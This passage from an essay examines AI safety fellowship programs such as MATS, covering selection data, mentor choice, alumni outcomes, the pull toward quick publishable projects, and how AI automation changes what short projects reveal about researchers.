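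The coding test was a poor guide too. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, part of the same analysis, looked at three cohorts. If you picked one applicant who passed MATS's bar and one who didn't, the one who passed had the higher coding score 70% to 78% of the time. But among the fellows, the correlation between coding scores and mentor ratings was close to zero (−0.11, −0.18 and +0.02), so rising test scores are weak evidence of better fellows.

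Fellows with higher coding scores also got somewhat lower ratings for "mission alignment" in all three cohorts. The admissions process could easily have produced this pattern, so it isn't clear support for Habryka. Someone who gets in with a weak coding score probably has another strength, such as a long commitment to AI safety, so coding skill and commitment can be negatively correlated among fellows even if they aren't among applicants. The same effect could also hide some of the value of coding skill. Each comparison included only about 60 to 70 fellows.

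The MATS analysis found that reviewers' assessments of an applicant's publication record were the most consistent predictor of later performance, and it recommended keeping them. This may be the most telling result for Wentworth's argument. Keeping the assessments is sensible if they predict how well a fellow will do, but it also puts someone who spent the previous year on a hard problem and has no paper to show for it at a disadvantage before any mentor has seen the application.

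None of these figures measures progress on a central problem. Mentors rate fellows on skill in their area, how well they carry out research, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment, and the four scores mostly rise and fall together. A fellow could get top marks for a project that Wentworth considers useless, and a poor rating for Alice wouldn't show whether she lacked ability or ELK was too hard. The ratings can help show whether MATS finds capable people, but not whether those people work on the right problems.

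### Who chooses the mentors

Mentors shape most MATS projects, so the choice of mentors probably affects the balance between hard and easy problems more than any coding test does. *MATS mentor selection*, written mainly by Daniel Filan, describes how MATS chose mentors for the winter 2024-25 program. The 87 people who applied to be mentors wanted 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to take 80.

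Twelve advisors from nonprofits, AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmakers scored the people applying to be mentors, with a median of four advisors per applicant. MATS generally accepted anyone averaging at least 7 out of 10. It then accepted some applicants with averages between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly in case the advisors shared a bias, and gave extra weight to specialists' scores in neglected areas. Filan calls this a "chain of trust", in which MATS picks advisors, who pick mentors, who pick fellows, who often pick the projects.

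This lets MATS staff support research that they aren't expert enough to judge. But an applicant with an unpopular view of which problems matter has to persuade several people who may not share it. An applicant whom two advisors consider essential and two consider pointless could easily average 5, and the rule for scores between 5 and 7 gives that person a chance but no guarantee.

Mentor selection can favor less popular research areas. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 52% of fellows' presentations were about interpretability. A year later, MATS accepted mentor applicants who worked on evaluations, oversight and control at a higher rate than those who worked on interpretability. Theoretical work may have become less common, however. By one commenter's rough count in late 2025, six mentors in an early cohort worked on what agency is, compared with only two of the five mentors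 in the latest agency track, even though the program had grown.

Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, made the complaint much more harshly under Kidd's post, writing that MATS had "kicked out" nearly all the mentors who worked on real problems in technical alignment and replaced them with mentors who worked on useless but easy problems. Kidd replied that this referred to two mentors. He said that both did important research, but that one seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a research fellow, and both already had a lot of support from PIBBSS, another research program. He added that MATS had consulted its selection committee and past fellows, and had offered to help both mentors hire.

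Gillen confirmed he had meant those two and said he didn't know the details. Within hours of posting the original comment, he had added a note calling it a very low-effort criticism without an argument. He praised MATS as the most impressively well-run organization he had come across and said it supported good research overall. But he didn't accept the committee as an excuse, because if most of the field has its priorities wrong, a committee drawn from the field will too. He thinks Kidd has a responsibility to do better, though he credited Kidd and other MATS staff for being willing to defend their research priorities directly.

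Two departures are weak evidence of a general purge. Gillen's point about committees is stronger, and Kidd partly grants it when he says that choosing a committee introduces some bias. Kidd described his remedy to a different commenter, who worried that AI companies and one large funder had too much influence on what safety organizations do. He wrote that MATS deliberately makes "diversity picks" among mentors and puts people who disagree with each other on the committee. That should help if someone on the committee can recognize good work on a central problem and there are enough mentors doing such work to pick from.

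Mentors also choose fellows with their own projects in mind. One commenter suggested that this makes them shortsighted, because they want the person most likely to finish the current project, who may not be the person who will do the most for AI safety over a career. The commenter thought MATS had enough applicants for each place to select for both.

A mentor who skimmed the posters at a recent MATS showcase thought a large majority of the projects were fairly shallow. The mentor accepted that deep work is hard to finish in three months, but saw few projects even heading that way. The mentor had spent a three-month internship in 2017 largely sitting and thinking about AI safety. This produced some blog posts and nothing very legible, but seemed to lead to deeper thinking later. For the next cohort, the mentor had picked fellows who would be happy to do the same. A newcomer with no technical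 background replied that finding a mentor who offered this had been incredibly difficult, because most seemed to want someone to test a very specific hypothesis.

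## What quick papers do for a career, and how organizers have responded

Anyone who wants to spend years on a central problem needs funding, and the people who offer jobs and grants have usually never met the newcomers who apply. They can't learn much from an application form. According to an analysis of MATS data, fellows' applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in their mentors' later ratings in three recent cohorts. A finished paper at least shows that its author can start and finish a piece of research.

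A quick paper also helps a newcomer get feedback. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* notes that the main way to get comments is to ask other researchers, and people who start alone usually don't know any. A busy researcher who wouldn't spend an hour on a stranger's half-formed thoughts may still read a short draft and say where it goes wrong.

Easier work can also make harder work possible later. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, one said that a workshop paper and the skills gained in the program had "led directly" to a job in alignment. Another was working on agent foundations at MIRI. A third was trying to break neural networks down into parts, hoping this would eventually let research on agent foundations "start properly".

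### What employers look for

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. MATS describes the results as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Interviewees mainly complained of a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so organizations are very wary of hiring the wrong person and look for people who need little supervision.

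They therefore give more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a strong endorsement from somebody whose judgment they trust, than to credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references don't help much, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". The mentor's opinion may be the most valuable thing a fellow takes away from a short program, followed by the paper.

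A mentor who has watched a fellow work on a hard problem for ten weeks can vouch for them even if they have no paper. But the employer has to know the mentor, and many employers want both a reference and a paper. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution from around January 2026, Kidd said that people need trusted references, technical ability and a deliverable with their name on it. He said that MATS still looks good on a fellow's résumé without a great deliverable, but that in many cases this won't be enough.

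Employers also told MATS that three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. Some wanted longer evaluations. Others suggested four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them screen four or five times as many people. Working on a central alignment problem with no established method probably requires more independence than most research does, so short programs are bad at revealing the quality that matters most for this work.

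Employers may not want what the field needs. When MATS published an earlier study of hiring in 2024, a commenter imagined a field with 10,000 interpretability researchers and ten people in agent foundations. Nearly all the jobs, money and concrete project ideas would be in interpretability, whichever area mattered more, and a program that supplied what employers asked for would keep it that way. The commenter thought MATS should try to change what funders support. A MATS organizer responded by posting some requests for proposals on Manifund, a grantmaking platform.

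### What happens to alumni

The 2024 MATS survey went to alumni of its first four programs, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were working on alignment, with 49% in a job or internship and 29% working independently. The share among all alumni surveyed could range from about 36%, if everyone who didn't reply had left the field, to about 90%, if they had all stayed.

MATS alumni evidently think that both the credential and the skills they gained helped them. When MATS asked how it had helped with job applications, 49% mentioned better skills and 38% mentioned legible career capital. A later survey, in the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents, with 32 mentions of better skills, 30 of a stronger résumé, 24 of professional connections and 21 of a mentor's reference. MATS warns that people with successful careers were more likely to respond.

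For its summer 2026 program, MATS advertised that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and that around 10% have co-founded AI safety startups. It didn't say how many alumni it had traced. Kidd said on the podcast that the 80% includes independent researchers living on grants.

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers 647 people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS and 52 from Apart Research. Clay found that roughly 80% were still in AI safety. He had no formal definition of an AI safety job and describes his method as "eyeballing it a bit". The dataset includes only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention it. About 11% had gone on to another fellowship, which suggests that one short program isn't always enough to get a job.

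Apart Research counts 30 placements at more than 20 organizations but doesn't say whether they came from its fellows or its hackathon participants. Thirty would be 29% of the fellows but well under 1% of the hackathon participants. Apart admits that it has collected only limited data on people at its local sites, but it has some striking individual cases, such as an engineer who joined METR largely because of a hackathon project. There don't seem to be any public figures on what SPAR's mentees go on to do. Clay found 13 people who had moved directly between SPAR and MATS, which tied for the most between any two programs.

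None of these figures shows what a program caused. MATS picks people with good track records who already want to work on AI safety, and many of them would have entered the field anyway. Most alumni who answered the 2024 survey thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS, but they were guessing, because they can't observe what they would have done otherwise.

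For summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more applicants on a waiting list. Following both groups for a few years would be a better test of the program than another alumni survey, although mentors ranked the people with offers higher to begin with. Randomly choosing which of the nearly tied applicants get offers would be better still. Either comparison would show whether MATS changes careers, but experts would need to read the work to judge whether the program produces progress on central problems.

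### The pull towards quick results

The mentor who picked fellows happy to sit and think for a whole program said that legible projects help fellows' careers most, even if mentors want careful thought. A fellow who follows the mentor's advice is at a disadvantage when applying for the next grant. The mentor ended with "We'll see how that goes", and no account of the result seems to have appeared.

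The pressure for quick results begins well before fellows publish a paper. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* counts publications by cohort. Of the 75 fellows whose latest program was in summer 2024, 57 had at least one publication, compared with 12 of the 87 from winter 2026, mainly because the winter fellows had had much less time. At the end of the program, most fellows have a poster, perhaps a draft, and their mentor's opinion of them. All the winter fellows contributed to the poster session, according to MATS (2026).

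Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks this pressure can do lasting harm. He disagreed with a suggestion that a physicist had nothing to lose by joining MATS, since even a useless project wouldn't make their current work less useful. He argued that the project would use up motivation and hope that could have gone into real research, and that the physicist would be, during the program and afterwards, among people who push each other towards streetlighting (working on what is easy to study instead of what matters). He thought the same person could start thinking about alignment from scratch with $30,000 a year, whereas at MATS they would soon be applying for the extension, writing to the Long-Term Future Fund (which makes grants to individual researchers), and wondering which fashionable topic to pick.

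Kidd replied that for new researchers, good mentorship and peers who attack their ideas are incredibly valuable. But he agreed that fellows shouldn't feel pushed to write highly competitive grant applications so early, and wrote that he would love to give some of them one to two years to explore without a six-month grant deadline.

The alumni survey gives some support to both of them. One person found short-term grants too stressful to continue with. Another complained that writing a research proposal and preparing a five-minute talk took quite a bit of time away from research. But a third praised MATS for easing the insecurity and "maladaptive urgency" common among newcomers, which is nearly the opposite of what Benson-Tilsen expects.

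The physicist's $30,000 would be only slightly more than the $27,000 that MATS budgeted for one summer fellow's stipend and computing in 2026, before housing and meals. If the physicist already has an approach to the problem, a quiet year seems like the better use of the money. Many newcomers don't have one, and could spend most of the year rediscovering objections that a mentor would have raised in the first week.

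### Would longer funding help?

The best-known evidence comes from biology. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) studied investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), which funds scientists for long periods, gives them a lot of freedom and tolerates early failure. They compared 73 of these investigators with 393 scientists who had won early-career prizes and had shorter, project-specific grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). After adjustment for differences between the groups, the HHMI investigators published 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than their own least-cited earlier work, as you'd expect from people taking bigger risks.

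The result may be too good to be true, according to the blog Nintil. Before their awards, the HHMI investigators already had 2.28 times as many top-1% papers as the comparison group, on average, and by the end of their careers they had 2.65 times as many. The ratio rose much less than the headline suggests, though the career totals include the earlier papers. The adjustments work only if HHMI chose people on qualities that appear in the data, but HHMI interviews its candidates, presumably to learn things the data don't show.

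Even if the effect is real, it's a weak argument for Kidd's proposal. HHMI looks for scientists who already have an independent research agenda and a major paper, rather than newcomers, and supports them for a median of 16 years. The study describes a typical NIH grant cycle as three years, and according to Nintil, most such grants lasted longer. One to two years of funding for alignment newcomers would therefore be shorter than what the study counted as short.

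Nintil also discusses a mathematical model that supports the opposite approach, which is to start many projects and stop the ones that don't show early promise. The model assumes a fixed pool of projects, but Nintil objects that researchers propose what they think will get funded. If they expect a funder to drop slow projects, they won't propose any, and the funder will never find out what it missed. This objection seems a better reason than the HHMI numbers to try longer funding in alignment, because it doesn't depend on newcomers resembling elite biologists.

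Around January 2026, Kidd said MATS was considering a residency of one to two years, but it was for senior researchers, who already have a record to show funders.

### What organizers have tried

Organizers most often respond by offering extensions. About 75% of all MATS fellows get one. Pivotal runs a nine-week fellowship in London where, according to its *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, most fellows finish a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages and about 70% of recent fellows continued for up to six months. A MATS fellow with the longest extension gets well over a year in total, which is within the range Kidd had in mind, but doesn't know this when choosing a problem. MATS could find out how much the uncertainty matters by promising some fellows the full period on the first day.

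Apart Research, by contrast, treats speed as a benefit. It says that participants "get research done as fast as they can", free of academic delays, and that publications at top venues give them the credentials to change careers. That makes sense for an engineer with a job who wants to find out in a weekend whether research suits them, but it offers little to someone whose problem needs a year of work before there is anything to submit.

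Refine, which Conjecture ran in 2022, tried to turn five participants into researchers with radically different agendas of their own. The organizer scored the result as zero out of five in *What I Learned Running Refine*. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were close to established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had moved into field-building, and one wanted more training first. All five would highly recommend the program, and several alignment researchers thought participants had come away with a deep understanding of the problem.

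The organizer blamed Refine's execution, saying that it had advertised in the usual effective altruism and rationalist forums, which attracted rather similar people, and that it should have started by having them critique ideas about alignment. It didn't run again, partly because MATS and other programs were growing and partly because the organizer thought research was a better use of the time. A commenter who knew the program found the verdict harsh, since truly new directions are rare even when everything goes right, and thought Refine had been far too short. A score of zero is weak evidence with only five people, because if each had a one-in-ten chance of finding a radically new agenda, a program would still score zero 59% of the time.

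AFFINE, a month-long residential seminar in 2026, dropped the requirement to produce output. Its 30 participants taught each other, argued at whiteboards and heard talks from visiting researchers. The organizers told them that nobody would judge them on what they produced, but the participants didn't believe it and kept trying to work out what the organizers secretly wanted. The organizers say it eventually helped to state outright that they wanted ambitious theory, and nothing that anyone could make much headway on in a month.

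Participants in AFFINE's month-long seminar rated its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6 out of 10. The organizers admit that they can't measure whether people thought more freely. Their early trouble is more informative than the rating because it suggests that newcomers already feel pressure to produce quick results when they arrive. Even if a program stops asking for papers, its participants know that their next funder will ask for them. The organizers want to add a fellowship for longer periods of thinking, which would address more of the problem than another month-long seminar.

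Kidd praised Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety, for backing new research bets, including PIBBSS and its long-shot projects on interpretability and agency. But he thinks the field's central ideas are still its best bets, and that a strong Iterator would be making a mistake by giving up experiments to look for a new paradigm.

### When AI can do the quick project

AI is now changing what people can infer about a researcher from a short project. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026), AI agents worked on ten measurable failures in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Projects like these suit a three-month fellowship well because someone has already described the failure and there is a number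 to improve.

AI is worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang tried three newer models in November, two scored near chance and one scored below it. These results don't show that a typical newcomer would do better. If Wentworth is right that most of the field has its priorities wrong, agreement with experts is also an imperfect measure of good judgment.

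A quick paper used to show that its author could write the code, run the experiment and make sense of the results. If an agent can do most of that, the paper is weaker evidence of the author's ability. It may still show that the author chose a good question and noticed when the agent was wrong, but a reader can't tell who did what as easily as someone who worked with the author. Automation therefore probably makes mentors' references more useful, as well as tests like the one Kidd describes for Neel Nanda's MATS stream. Applicants spend ten hours on an interpretability problem of their choice, with AI if they like, and have to find something interesting.

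Employers interviewed by MATS said that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors, who often accept badly designed code. They expect to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. For now they mostly want Iterators, but a majority of the technical organizations expect Connectors to become more valuable within two years. Kidd guessed that Amplifiers, who help research teams grow, would be the most sought-after within a year or two. He thought demand for Connectors might also surge once AI agents made it easier to test their theories.

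AFFINE's organizers go further and argue that progress on alignment will increasingly depend on people who can find the right question, because AI improves fastest at well-specified problems with checkable answers. If they are right, a newcomer who spends a year struggling to understand agency may be learning a scarcer skill than one who publishes three benchmarks.

Kidd said on the podcast that "no one is hiring" Connectors, because the good ones are already well known and often run their own organizations. A commenter on the MATS study asked what would happen if the predicted jobs for Connectors and Amplifiers never appeared, and whether anyone had checked the forecasts from 2024. The study's author hadn't formally checked them but thought they had been right in direction, and suggested looking again in two years.
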